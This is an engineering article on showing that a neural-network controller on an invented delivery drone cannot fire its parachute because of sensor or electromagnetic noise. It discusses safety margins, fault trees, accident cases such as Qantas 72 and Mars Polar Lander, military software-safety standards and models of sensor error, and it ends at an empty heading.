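# Showing that a learned controller cannot trigger an irreversible action because of sensor or signal noise

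## What has to be shown, and what a learned controller changes

Some machines can take actions that nobody can stop or undo once they have begun, such as firing a drone's parachute, delivering a shock from a defibrillator, or cutting a rocket stage's engine. An electrical command lasting a fraction of a second often triggers these irreversible actions, and electrical disturbances or faulty sensor readings can imitate or provoke that command. Before the machine goes into service, its engineers have to show that noise will not trigger the action. They worry about both false actuation, in which the action happens when it should not, and missed actuation, in which it does not happen when it should.

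The concern that stray signals could trigger an irreversible action predates computer control. Makers of electric blasting caps have long warned customers about nearby radio transmitters, according to the US Department of Defense's *Electromagnetic Environmental Effects Requirements for Systems* (2010, since replaced by a newer revision). The command to act used to come from a person or a simple fixed rule, but now it may come from a learned controller, whose mapping from sensor readings to commands is fitted to data, usually in the form of a neural network. *Towards safe and robust neural network controllers at CERN* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, increasingly explore neural networks as parts of control systems or as full replacements for them.

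### From the sensor to the actuator

A sensor converts a physical quantity, such as acceleration or air pressure, into an electrical signal, which is then converted into a number. The controller takes in these numbers and issues a command. The command is only a weak logic signal, so it goes to a driver circuit, whose switches connect a battery to the actuator. The actuator turns the current into motion, heat or an explosion. For one-time actions, the actuator is often an initiator, a device that turns an electrical pulse into a single explosive, thermal or mechanical output (standards call it an electrically initiated device). Most initiators contain a bridgewire, a small resistive element that heats up when current flows through it and sets off the charge.

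The example used from here on is an invented delivery drone with invented numbers. A neural network on board reads an accelerometer and a barometer 100 times a second and computes a score, g, which stays above 0 in ordinary flight. When g reaches 0, the network commands the drone to stop its motors and fire a parachute through an electric initiator. The initiator has a maximum no-fire current of 1 A, meaning the largest current that sets off no more than 0.1% of initiators of that design, at 95% confidence. The 1 A value is realistic, since the Department of Defense notes that ordnance designers often use initiators rated at one amp and one watt.

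Products like this exist, but without a learned controller. *DJI Matrice 200 V1* (2021), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a parachute unit that an operator had fitted to a survey drone. When the unit's own sensors detect a free fall, it disconnects the drone's batteries to keep the propellers out of the parachute cords, then releases the parachute with a pyrotechnic charge.

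Noise can cause a false actuation by two routes. On the sensing route, it corrupts what the controller reads. For example, the accelerometer registers a fall that is not happening, g reaches 0, and every part downstream works as designed. The noise need not be electrical. Vibration most likely set off the survey drone's parachute over Inverness, and Amazon paused its drone deliveries in early 2025 over concerns that dust was disturbing the altitude sensors, as FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports.

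On the wiring route, electromagnetic interference (EMI) enters the circuit downstream of the controller. EMI is unwanted voltage or current caused by electromagnetic fields or conducted disturbances. The leads to the initiator act as an antenna, and if they pick up enough radio energy, it heats the bridgewire until the charge fires without a command. EMI can also operate the switches in the driver circuit, so that the battery supplies the firing current. India's defence research organisation, DRDO, calls the first case direct initiation and the second indirect initiation.

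Each route needs its own evidence. Even a flawless proof about the network does not cover the current in the firing leads, and a perfectly shielded firing circuit will still pass on a mistaken command. Interference inside the processor that runs the network falls between the two routes, but in a proof it belongs with the wiring route, because the command then no longer follows from the readings.

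### Decibels

Engineers express the safety of the wiring route as a margin, which is the ratio of the level a part withstands to the level the disturbance produces in it. They usually give the margin in decibels (dB), calculated as 10 log10(P1/P2) for powers and 20 log10(I1/I2) for currents or voltages. The two formulas give the same value for a fixed resistance because power grows with the square of the current (P = I²R), and squaring a ratio doubles its logarithm.

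A 6 dB margin means that the part withstands twice the current that the disturbance causes (10^(6/20) ≈ 2.0), or four times the power (10^(6/10) ≈ 4.0). On the invented drone, whose initiator has a no-fire current of 1 A, this margin would let interference drive up to 0.5 A through the bridgewire.

The Department of Defense requires a margin of 16.5 dB for initiators whose accidental firing would endanger safety. In current, 10^(16.5/20) is 6.7, so the induced current may reach about 15% of the no-fire current, or 0.15 A on the drone. The heating is then about a forty-fifth of what the no-fire current would produce. The standard derives the margin from an older 15% rule by taking 20 log10(0.15), which is −16.5. The result is negative only because the induced current is in the numerator. It is easy to use the power formula by mistake, which turns the same 15% current ratio into 8.2 dB and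 makes a sound design appear to fail.

### What "cannot" can mean

In everyday speech, "the parachute cannot fire by accident" means that it will never happen. Nobody can show that by testing every possible case. In *Why do we need new standards for EMI Functional Safety Risks?*, Armstrong and Pissoort (2019) consider a small digital system with four 8-bit inputs and sixteen on-off switches. It has 2^48 possible input combinations, about 2.8 × 10^14, and at 100 nanoseconds per combination, testing each one once would take 326 days. To learn how the system behaves in a radio field, a tester would have to repeat all of these tests at every test frequency. They calculate that this would take about 207 years for the range from 10 to 100 MHz, with the antenna in a single position.

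What engineers can offer instead is a proof under stated assumptions, a measured margin, or a probability bound with a confidence level.

The proof comes closest to the everyday meaning of "cannot". An engineer defines a disturbance set, which contains all the sensor errors the proof must cover, and then shows mathematically that no error in the set brings g to 0. For errors in the set, "cannot" is literally true. But the set is a guess about which errors will occur. Armstrong and Pissoort are pessimistic about such guesses for EMI, because the people who write the common European test standards claim to cover 80 to 95% of typical daily or weekly disturbances, and rare ones are not covered. Making the set enormous doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough sensor error looks exactly like a real fall, and in a real fall the drone has to fire. Any trigger that depends on sensors therefore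 has some error that will set it off, and the proof can only show that this error lies outside the set. The proof also covers the network only as a mathematical function, which leaves out the chip, the connectors and the leads.

A measured margin is evidence about the hardware. Technicians expose the drone to a strong field, measure the effect on the bridgewire and compare it with the no-fire level. The result holds for that drone in the field the laboratory could produce. The next drone off the line may have differently routed cables or a badly terminated shield, and all drones age. The Department of Defense gives these variations, together with measurement uncertainty, as the reason for requiring margins. A margin of 16.5 dB, a factor of 6.7, is therefore less generous than it sounds, because part of it has to cover differences between units and errors of measurement. Measuring a margin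 also requires a way to tell how close the hardware is to failure. This is possible with a bridgewire because its temperature rises with the current. According to the standard, engineers have largely stopped trying to measure margins for ordinary circuits because they lacked techniques to tell how close a circuit was to being upset.

Repeated trials put an upper bound on the probability of failure. *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2512* (2023), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on devices that soften a drone's crash, calls for at least 30 representative activation tests of a parachute, all successful, to demonstrate 90% reliability. A parachute that worked only 90% of the time would have a 0.9^30, or about 4%, chance of passing all 30 tests. Thirty successes therefore rule out reliability below 90% with about 96% confidence, provided that the tests resemble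 real service, but the parachute could still fail one time in ten.

Bounds of this kind are also misleading when they are stated in the wrong unit. The invented drone computes its score 360,000 times an hour, so if the readings were independent, a one-in-a-million chance of false actuation per reading would mean a false actuation about every three hours of flight. Such bounds also appear within the other kinds of evidence. For example, the drone's margin starts from 1 A, a statistical figure that allows up to one initiator in a thousand to fire at that current.

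### What changes when a network replaces a threshold

The parachute unit in the AAIB report fires if the total acceleration stays below 3 m/s² for 300 milliseconds. A hovering drone measures 9.81 m/s², so a sensor error would have to lower the measurement by more than 6.81 m/s² and keep it there for 0.3 seconds without a break. At 100 readings a second, that would be about thirty readings in a row. An engineer can therefore work out from the rule which noise to look for, although this doesn't make the rule safe, as the flight over Inverness suggests.

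That calculation no longer works when a network replaces the fixed rule. One reason is that the fixed rule uses a single number, while a network may combine current and recent readings from several sensors. On the drone, an accelerometer error and a barometer error that are each harmless alone might together bring g to 0, and tests that disturb one sensor at a time would miss the combination.

Nobody wrote the boundary down, either. It is the set of readings at which g equals 0, and training determines it through the network's weights. The boundary is definite, and a computer can evaluate g at any point, but no line in a specification states it for a reviewer to check. Fink and colleagues contrast neural networks, which can behave unpredictably, with conventional model-based control, which engineers construct to behave predictably. They cite adversarial examples, which are inputs with small,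 deliberately chosen alterations that change the output drastically. These examples establish that bad points can lie close to ordinary readings, but because someone has to search for them, they don't establish how often random noise lands on such a point.

A network's score also need not change in proportion to the noise. If the score were a weighted sum of the readings, doubling an error would double its effect, so a controller that tolerated a large error would also tolerate a smaller one of the same shape. A network's score may barely change as an error grows and then drop sharply. It may also dip to 0 at a moderate error and recover at a larger one, so a drone could pass a test at the highest noise level and fail at half that level.

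Electronics can do something similar without any network. Armstrong and Pissoort mention two situations in which equipment withstood fields of up to 100 V/m with the usual test modulation, but no more than 10 mV/m when the modulation matched the circuit's own operating frequency, a difference of a factor of 10,000, or 80 dB. In its margin tests, the Department of Defense lets engineers extrapolate from a weak test field to the full one only for components that respond linearly. A network does not respond linearly, so the rule excludes it.

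An engineer who edits the fixed rule changes one number and knows which one. Retraining can change every weight at once, and the decision boundary may move in places unrelated to the reason for retraining. Whatever the team proved or measured about the old network's decisions therefore does not carry over to the new one. Evidence about the wiring mostly does, because the leads pick up the same current whatever the weights are. A team that retrains every month has to repeat the work on the network's decisions every month, but can keep the wiring evidence until the hardware changes.

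A network can still be a good choice. With enough examples, it might learn to tell vibration from a real fall, which a single threshold on acceleration does poorly. Fink and colleagues cite the promise of near-optimal performance as the attraction. But with a network, someone has to establish by analysis what can be read directly from the one-line rule.

### Why never acting is no solution

A drone could avoid every false actuation by never firing its parachute, but it could then fall on people below when a motor failed. EASA therefore expects evidence that a parachute works when the operator has lost control of the drone and that it adds no risk of its own. EASA's slides on the guidance give inadvertent activation as an example of a malfunction that must not make the operation less safe. A false actuation can be as bad as the fall the parachute was meant to prevent. In a case behind *Safety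 recommendation no. 589* (2023) from the STSB, the Swiss accident investigators, a drone triggered its own parachute, the connecting rope broke, and the drone hit a forest floor at full speed.

Interference can also cause missed actuations. The Department of Defense warns that repeated weak currents may desensitise an initiator so that it does not fire when needed.

Measures against false actuation tend to worsen the response to a real emergency, and sometimes the effect is easy to compute. The survey drone's parachute unit waits 300 milliseconds before it fires. In that time a drone in free fall drops 0.44 m and reaches 2.9 m/s, which hardly matters. A two-second wait would reject far more noise, but the drone would fall almost 20 m, a fifth of the height that the drone over Inverness had.

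## Listing the irreversible actions and every path to them

If a path to the actuator is not listed, no one will test it or prove it safe. Engineers therefore start by listing every irreversible action the machine can take, the phases of operation in which each one must not happen, and every signal path that leads to it.

### Actions and phases

The command on the invented drone stops the motors and fires the parachute. These two effects need separate entries because either can happen without the other. If the motors stop and the parachute stays packed, the drone falls. If the parachute fires while the motors are running, the propellers can catch its cords.

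The drone should fire its parachute only in a real fall, and only when it is high enough for the canopy to open. Firing in storage, on the workbench, during take-off, in ordinary flight or after landing is a false actuation. The inventory must include these phases because firing can be wrong even when the sensor reading is correct. If a technician knocks the drone off a one-metre bench, its accelerometer correctly measures 0.45 seconds of free fall. The survey drone's rule requires only 0.3 seconds, so a drone using it would fire in the workshop if someone had left it armed. A requirement limited to "do not fire unless the drone is falling" would allow this.

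### Working backwards from the actuator

Engineers find more of the unintended paths by working backwards from the action, because those who trace signals forwards from the sensors tend to follow the connections that the designers intended. The engineer starts with the last physical event before the action and asks at each step what else could have caused that event.

On the drone, the last event is current heating the bridgewire. The current comes from the battery through the driver's switches, or a field induces it in the leads. The switches close when a voltage arrives on the command line or when interference operates them directly. That voltage comes from the processor or from interference on the line. The processor sends the command because g has reached 0 or because a fault has corrupted the calculation. If the calculation is sound, g reached 0 because of the accelerometer readings,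 the barometer readings or both. The trace ends at causes outside the machine, such as a radio transmitter or vibration.

A diagram of these paths is called a fault tree. Engineers can later add probabilities to it, but it is useful without them. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, a review by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory of a failed Mars mission, describes an error that would have stopped the lander from switching to its backup receiver if the main one failed during descent. Design reviews, code reviews and tests all missed the error. Engineers found it only after the loss, when a fault tree led them to re-examine the code, and the review board recommended drawing such trees before planning the tests.

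For the invented drone, the trace gives five paths:

| Path | How it leads to firing | Do the motors stop? | What a flight log would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted accelerometer | The readings imitate a fall and g reaches 0 | Yes | g at 0, odd acceleration |
| Corrupted barometer | The readings imitate a rapid descent and g reaches 0 | Yes | g at 0, odd pressure |
| Upset processor or memory | A wrong calculation brings g to 0, or the processor sends the command regardless of g | Perhaps | Normal readings, with g wrong or missing |
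| Disturbed command line | Interference imitates the command and the driver connects the battery | Only if they share the line | g above 0, driver switched on |
| Current induced in the initiator leads | The current heats the bridgewire directly | No | g above 0, driver off |

Different paths to what looks like the same unwanted action can have different consequences. A corrupted sensor reading triggers the whole intended sequence, so the motors stop before the parachute opens. Stray current in the leads fires the parachute into propellers that are still turning, which can do more damage.

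The two sensor rows cover everything between the sensing element and the network's input, including cables, converters and any processor inside the sensor. They also include errors that bring g to 0 only in combination. The rows of the table are not independent, since one strong transmitter could disturb several of the listed paths at once.

### Upsets in the processor and its memory

An electrical transient, a dip in the supply voltage or a high-energy particle can flip a bit in the memory that stores a neural network's weights. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the last bit of its fraction changes it by about 0.00000006, which is harmless. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to 1.7 × 10^38, and that one weight may then determine the value of g on its own. Small processors often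 store weights as 8-bit integers instead, which limits the damage, but the worst single flip still shifts a weight by half of its full range.

A flipped weight also affects all 100 calculations a second until the software reloads the memory. A flip in an intermediate result disappears when the next calculation starts 10 milliseconds later, but that can be too late, because the drone fires as soon as g reaches 0. A proof about the network covers neither error. The usual remedy for memory errors is a checksum, a number calculated from the stored weights that changes if they change. It can catch the flipped weight but not the corrupted intermediate result.

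Fixed rules have this weakness too, but the survey drone's threshold occupies only a few bytes, while even a small network has thousands of weights that a bit flip could change.

### Paths that engineers missed

A processor fault can also produce false values that look like sensor data, as happened on Qantas flight 72. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending brief false values, or spikes. These units supply flight data such as the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Two minutes later, the flight control computers reacted to the spikes by pitching the aircraft nose-down. This injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members, harm that pilots could not undo by reversing the pitch command.

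*In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), a report by Australia's transport accident investigators (ATSB), concludes that the unit's processor module had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. ATSB considers the flight computers' algorithm for rejecting bad angle-of-attack data generally very effective, but it could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. Tests that varied the spacing between spikes might have exposed this weakness. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm, and ATSB says wrong data from any one of the three units no longer affects it.

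Service experience would have been a poor way to find this path, because the accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. The investigators did not establish what set off the fault. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* mentions long-running speculation about a nearby naval radio station, but the investigation report attributed the spikes only to some rare internal or external event. An engineer can still list "the right value under the wrong label" as a path and test the controller against it without knowing what would cause it.

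On Schiaparelli, a European test lander that crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016, the faulty signal lasted about a second. After its parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km, the lander rotated faster than expected. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* explains that this briefly saturated the inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation, by exceeding its range. The sensor reported the saturation, but the software could not handle the warning, according to Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*. The software treated the maximum rate as the true rate and added it up over time, although the lander was swinging back and forth. Its estimate of the lander's orientation was therefore off by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.

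The error took effect later, when the radar began measuring the distance to the ground. The software converted this slanted distance to a height by multiplying it by the cosine of the tilt, which is negative beyond 90 degrees, so a good radar measurement produced a negative altitude. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) gives the true altitude as about 3.7 km. The software released the parachute early and ran the braking thrusters for about three seconds instead of thirty. The lander hit the ground at around 150 m/s, according to BBC News' *Schiaparelli*.

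Two simple checks would have caught the error, because a lander hanging from a parachute cannot be upside down and one that is still falling cannot be below the surface. Spaceflight101 notes that the software had no such sanity checks on its estimates. The inquiry believed that, with other checks in place, the lander could still have touched down safely even after the software mishandled the saturation.

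Mars Polar Lander is the best documented of the three cases, although the evidence about the accident is indirect. NASA lost contact with the lander on 3 December 1999. JPL concluded that, if the lander was still healthy at that point, its descent engines probably shut down about 40 m above the ground. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and the software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of contact to keep the lander from tipping over. But the legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 m, and the jolt could make the sensors falsely signal a touchdown.

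The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and accepted a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. This rule rejects every pulse shorter than 10 milliseconds and accepts every pulse of 20 milliseconds or more. Between those lengths, the outcome depends on when the pulse begins. If it begins at a random time, a 12-millisecond pulse has a 20% chance of covering two readings, and a 16-millisecond pulse has a 60% chance. JPL reported pulses of 5 to 33 milliseconds in the leg tests. Engineers also unfolded the legs of a sister lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and both times at least one pulse would have shut down the engines.

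The software could not stop the engines until the radar detected an altitude of 40 m, but this did not protect against a false touchdown signal at 1,500 m, because the software stored the signal as a flag and never cleared it. At 40 m it checked whether any sensor was stuck in the touchdown position. None was, since the pulse had ended about a minute earlier. With the sensor apparently healthy, the flag set and shutdown enabled, the software would have stopped the engines at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at 20 to 22 m/s.

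One line of code that clears the flag before each check prevents this, and engineers added it to the next lander's software. They had several chances to find the problem earlier. A system requirement prohibited using the touchdown data above a set altitude, but the software specification omitted it, so nobody tested for it. A leg test on 16 June 1997 revealed the pulses, but reviewers did not consider them when they examined the code two weeks later, and the engineer responsible for the sensor was absent. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error kept the sensor signals from reaching the computer. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

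The team tested a sensor that was permanently stuck on, and the software handled it correctly. This gave the engineers some confidence, but the shorter fault was the dangerous one. They discovered the error only when someone testing the sister lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go of it, and saw the engines shut down anyway. The lost lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can confirm that the same thing happened to it. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* calls the evidence compelling but does not rule out other causes.

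JPL also found a path on the wiring route. When the supply voltage jumped, the unit that fired the lander's explosive devices could let a very short pulse through its switches. The pulse had far less energy than firing required, but the ground test equipment registered only pulses above a threshold higher than the devices' no-fire level. In principle, a channel could have passed the test while carrying a pulse strong enough to fire a device, though the board considered this implausible. The invented drone's team would make the same mistake if it monitored the initiator leads with a detector that responds only above 2 A when the initiator's no-fire current is 1 A.

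### What carries over to a learned controller

None of these machines had a learned controller. People wrote the logic and other people could read it, but they still missed the paths to the irreversible actions. Most of the causes would be the same with a network. For example, the people who knew about the pulse in the lander's legs did not work on the software, and using a network would not have changed that. JPL's first recommendation, to identify every hardware input to the decision logic and document how it behaves, applies equally to a network's inputs.

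The effect of a brief disturbance can also persist wherever the software stores a value, such as the flag in Mars Polar Lander's software or the orientation in Schiaparelli's. If a network takes a window of recent measurements as input, a spike remains in that input until the window moves past it. A recurrent network, which reuses its own earlier results as input, may retain the effect for longer. The inventory for a learned controller therefore has to include stored values as well as wires.

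The remedies are harder to apply to the drone. Schiaparelli's software calculated an altitude, so a programmer could have added a line to reject negative values. The drone's network might go straight from the readings to g without calculating an altitude, and its engineers would then have to calculate one separately to check for implausible values. JPL also recommended flow diagrams because logic errors are easier to spot in them than in code. A diagram of a network would show only layers of sums, so a reviewer could not tell from it which readings lead to firing.

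### Classifying the action by severity and autonomy

With the inventory complete, the team has to decide how much scrutiny the software needs. For US military systems, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) bases this on the severity of the possible accident and the software's degree of control over it. The most severe category, catastrophic, includes any accident that could kill someone. The degree of control has five categories, applied here to variants of the invented drone:

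| Category | The software's role | The drone belongs here if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nothing can step in before the accident | The network's command fires the initiator directly |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | A separate monitor has time to cancel the command |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else has to complete, with independent protection against faults | The initiator fires only if independent circuits also agree |
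| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information that nobody needs to act on to avoid an accident | The pilot sees g as background information |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control and supplies no safety-related information | The drone records g for later research |

A network that fires the initiator without a human falls into category 1 unless something independent can intervene. A pilot watching a screen does not change the category, because the initiator fires within milliseconds once current flows. The severity for the drone is also catastrophic, because the drone could fall on someone after either a false or a missed actuation.

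Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, explain that the standard combines severity and control into a criticality index, and that catastrophic software in category 1 or 2 receives index 1, the most demanding level. Its developers then have to analyse the code itself, for example by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. This is easy for the survey drone's rule, whose only two conditions are how low the acceleration is and for how long. But a network consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and runs nearly the same instructions for every reading, so a single flight can exercise almost all of the code without revealing where the boundary lies.

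Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that completing all the required tasks for such a network would probably be impossible, and they recommend reducing its control instead. In category 3, a catastrophic function receives index 2, which does not require the code-level analysis. In their fictional example of a robot that delivers hazardous packages, a separate function gives the network control of navigation only when the robot is close to the recipient.

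This is sensible advice, but the lower index reflects the design around the network, not a better understanding of the network. If the second circuit on the drone read the same accelerometer, one corrupted signal could satisfy both, and the move to category 3 would be purely nominal.

The next version of the standard, revision F, was meant to fill the gap on machine learning, but there is no sign that the Department of Defense has issued it. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the amended revision E as current, and the Department of the Air Force's safety instruction *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (1 May 2026) still cites revision E.

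A draft of revision F has existed since January 2021. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, quotes the draft's cover letter, which calls revision E's guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The letter points out that software safety analysis has long assumed deterministic software. The draft added machine learning to the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors, but its criticality index for AI was still unfinished.

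There may never be a revision F. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt a civilian standard instead. Meanwhile, a team with a network in category 1 has to propose its own substitute for the code-level analysis and persuade the safety authority to accept it.

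## Describing the noise

The inventory shows where noise can enter the drone. A proof about the network also needs a disturbance set, a written description of how large the resulting error in a reading can be, how long it can last and what shape it can take. Engineers seldom know the error in advance, but they know which transmitters stand near a flight path and have to work out from this how far off the accelerometer's readings could be.

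### From a radio field to a false reading

A transmitter creates an electric field, measured in volts per metre (V/m). The Department of Defense's *Requirements for the Control of Electromagnetic Interference Characteristics of Subsystems and Equipment* (2026), an equipment test standard known as MIL-STD-461H, gives a field of 1.73 V/m at one metre from a typical 100-milliwatt wireless device. Halving the distance doubles the field, so a small transmitter on board can matter more than a powerful one far away.

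The team first has to choose the strongest field that the drone must tolerate. Published tables are a starting point, but they can be too severe. Sandia National Laboratories' *Mil-Std-464C and Mil-Std-464D Electromagnetic Radiation Environment Evaluation* (2025) explains that the US military's table for ordnance covers every source that any system in military custody may encounter, including some that a particular system will never meet. Suppose the team instead surveys the drone's routes and finds at most 20 V/m, near a mast that sends short data messages. This number is invented, like all the drone's other numbers.

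The field drives a current along the drone's cables and along the initiator leads, which need a separate margin. The current peaks at frequencies where the cable resonates. Based on the worst measurements on aircraft, the Department of Defense puts this peak at 1.5 mA per V/m, or 30 mA at 20 V/m. A drone's cables are much shorter than an aircraft's and resonate at higher frequencies, so 30 mA is a cautious estimate for most transmitters.

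The drone's accelerometer produces a voltage, which an amplifier boosts before a converter turns it into a number. Suppose the cable's shield and filter let 100 mV of interference through to the amplifier. The interference oscillates millions of times a second, so one might expect it to average out over the 10 milliseconds between readings.

Interference from a transmitter shifts an amplifier's average output because no amplifier is perfectly linear. The output contains a term proportional to the input voltage v and a small term proportional to v². If the interference is v = A cos(ωt), then v² = A²/2 + (A²/2) cos(2ωt). The second part oscillates and averages out, but the first is constant, so the output stays shifted while the transmitter is on. Engineers call this rectification, and Texas Instruments (2024), a chip maker, attributes it to diodes inside the amplifier.

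The shift is proportional to A², so doubling the field quadruples it. A filter placed after the amplifier can't remove the shift, because it can't distinguish a constant shift from a real change in acceleration.

*EMI Rejection Ratio of Operational Amplifiers* (Hall and Kuehl, 2011) describes how to measure an amplifier's immunity to electromagnetic interference between 10 MHz and 6 GHz. Suppose the amplifier for a drone's accelerometer has a rejection ratio of 20 dB, so that 100 mV of interference causes a 10 mV offset. If the accelerometer produces 25 mV for each m/s², the network receives an acceleration reading that is off by 0.4 m/s².

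Interference from a nearby transmitter can be larger than the signal being measured. In a Texas Instruments demonstration, a half-watt transmitter 46 cm from a heart-monitor circuit moved the output from 2.5 V to 4.0 V, while the heartbeat spanned only about 1 V. The circuit amplified its input 2,500 times, so an offset of 0.6 mV at the input was enough to cause the 1.5 V shift.

Sampling can also turn fast interference into a slow signal, an effect called aliasing. The offset from rectification follows the strength of the transmission, and many transmissions vary in strength. If the strength rises and falls 1,003 times a second and the network reads the sensor 100 times a second, each reading falls slightly later in the cycle than the one before. The readings then form a 3 Hz wave, because 1,003 is 3 more than the nearest multiple of 100. This wave could easily be mistaken for the drone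 bobbing in the wind. A filter that removes everything above 50 Hz before the converter prevents aliasing, but it still lets through the average of the offset.

Many accelerometers convert the signal to a number internally and send that number over a digital link. Interference on the link has no effect until it is strong enough to flip a bit, but a single flipped bit can cause a large error. If a sensor with a range of ±16 g (16 times the acceleration of gravity) sends 16-bit readings, flipping the top bit changes the reading by 157 m/s². An error-detecting code lets the software reject such a reading, but the software then needs a rule for what to use in its place.

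### The forms that errors take

In the table below, x is the true value, y is the reading and e = y − x is the error. The subscript t numbers the readings.

| Error | Formula or sketch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded additive error | −ε ≤ e_t ≤ ε at every reading | Ordinary sensor noise with a known limit |
| Bias | e_t = b at every reading | Poor calibration |
| Spike | e_t = A at one reading, 0 at the others | A flipped bit on the sensor's link |
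| Burst | −A ≤ e_t ≤ A for up to L readings in a row, 0 otherwise | A short radio message |
| Saturation | y_t = M whenever x_t exceeds M | Schiaparelli's rotation sensor |
| Dropout | No y_t arrives, so the software fills in a value | A damaged message |
| Frozen value | y_t = y_s at every reading after s | A sensor that stops updating |
| Patterned image corruption | From some row onwards, row r of the image shows row r + k of the scene | Lost rows in a camera image |

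A proof that holds for every additive error up to ε also covers every bias, spike and burst up to ε. But a bound wide enough for a 157 m/s² spike would also cover the difference between the acceleration readings for hovering and falling. The team therefore has to limit the duration of the error as well as its size, and may have to remove the largest spikes before they reach the network.

An accelerometer in free fall measures 0, so if the drone's software replaces missing readings with 0, a dropout produces the same readings as a fall. Repeating the last good reading makes false actuation less likely, but if a long dropout starts during a hover, the network will keep receiving hover readings and might miss a real fall.

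### What Gaussian noise leaves out

Engineers often test a controller by adding Gaussian noise, meaning random errors that follow a bell curve, usually drawn independently for each reading. This models the small fluctuations in any sensor reasonably well. The standard model in *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* (2026) adds a slowly varying bias to the random noise, but neither model describes interference well.

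*MR-Compass* (2026), a study that tracked patients' heads during brain scans, measured accelerometer noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 g, or about 0.05 m/s². With the same noise and no other source of error, the drone's accelerometer would have less than a one in 10^59 chance of reading at least 0.8 m/s² too low, but the data mast could cause such an error with every message.

Adding more noise doesn't fix this. With a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s², single errors of that size become common, but the errors still change direction at random. The chance that ten readings in a row are all at least 0.8 m/s² too low is about one in 100 million. Rectification produces just this sort of error, but a simulation of a million ten-reading sequences would have only a 1% chance of including it.

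Gaussian noise does not represent bias or isolated spikes. Bias never averages out, and the spikes can be many times larger than the usual noise. Saturation, dropouts and frozen values are not additive noise, and a frozen sensor fluctuates less than a healthy one. In an image, Gaussian noise changes each pixel separately, whereas interference may shift entire rows. Even when errors are additive and bounded, random sampling rarely produces the worst combination that the bound allows.

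A better test applies each type of error separately. *Elevator-VIGS* (2026), a study of robots that ride in lifts, added white noise, a wandering bias, a sudden bias step, a steady drift and a scale error to the accelerometer readings. For the step, the drift and the scale error, the typical effect on the robot's estimated height stayed within 3 cm of the error model's prediction. A drone team would still have to add bursts, dropouts and frozen values.

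### Errors that researchers have measured

Cameras provide the clearest recent evidence of interference reaching a sensor's output. In a laboratory, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately exposed camera modules, connected by cable to a small computer, to electromagnetic interference (*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*). The interference scattered noisy dots over the images and removed entire rows of pixels, which left coloured strips.

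*A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024) explains what causes the strips. Each pixel in a typical camera measures only one colour, in a pattern that alternates from row to row, and software fills in the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. When a row goes missing, the next row takes its place, so the software treats blue measurements as green and green as red. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), the interference laid translucent red, green and blue bands over the scene without hiding it, so the image would pass a check that only looks for missing or blank frames.

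Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which interference reduced the performance of image-recognition software by more than 50% in some cases. They also say that cameras remained vulnerable in systems that complied with the rules on electromagnetic compatibility (EMC), the field concerned with keeping equipment working despite interference. Because the experimenters chose their signals to disturb the camera, the results are good evidence of the forms an error can take, but little evidence of how often accidental interference would cause one.

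Recent measurements of inertial sensors mostly concern other causes of error. *Recording Hand-Held Laparoscopic Instrument Motion in the Operating Room* (2026) reports preparatory work in which one sensor chip recalibrated its accelerometer during use without warning. The measured acceleration of a stationary sensor jumped by 6.3%, or about 0.6 m/s², within 13 minutes. The study also shows how much a magnetic compass depends on its surroundings. Between two sessions on one day, the average magnetic field on the bench fell by 21%, and the largest drift in heading over 30 seconds rose from 0.05 to 2.66 degrees. Tilt measurements from the accelerometer drifted by no more than 0.19 degrees.

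In *MR-Compass*, the accelerometer's average reading differed from gravity by only 0.01 g, or 0.1 m/s², even though it was inside a brain scanner. None of this shows how a nearby radio mast affects an accelerometer. Recent measurements of that effect are hard to find, and the results would depend on the particular cable, filter and amplifier anyway, so the drone's team has to measure it on their own hardware.

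### What equipment tests cover

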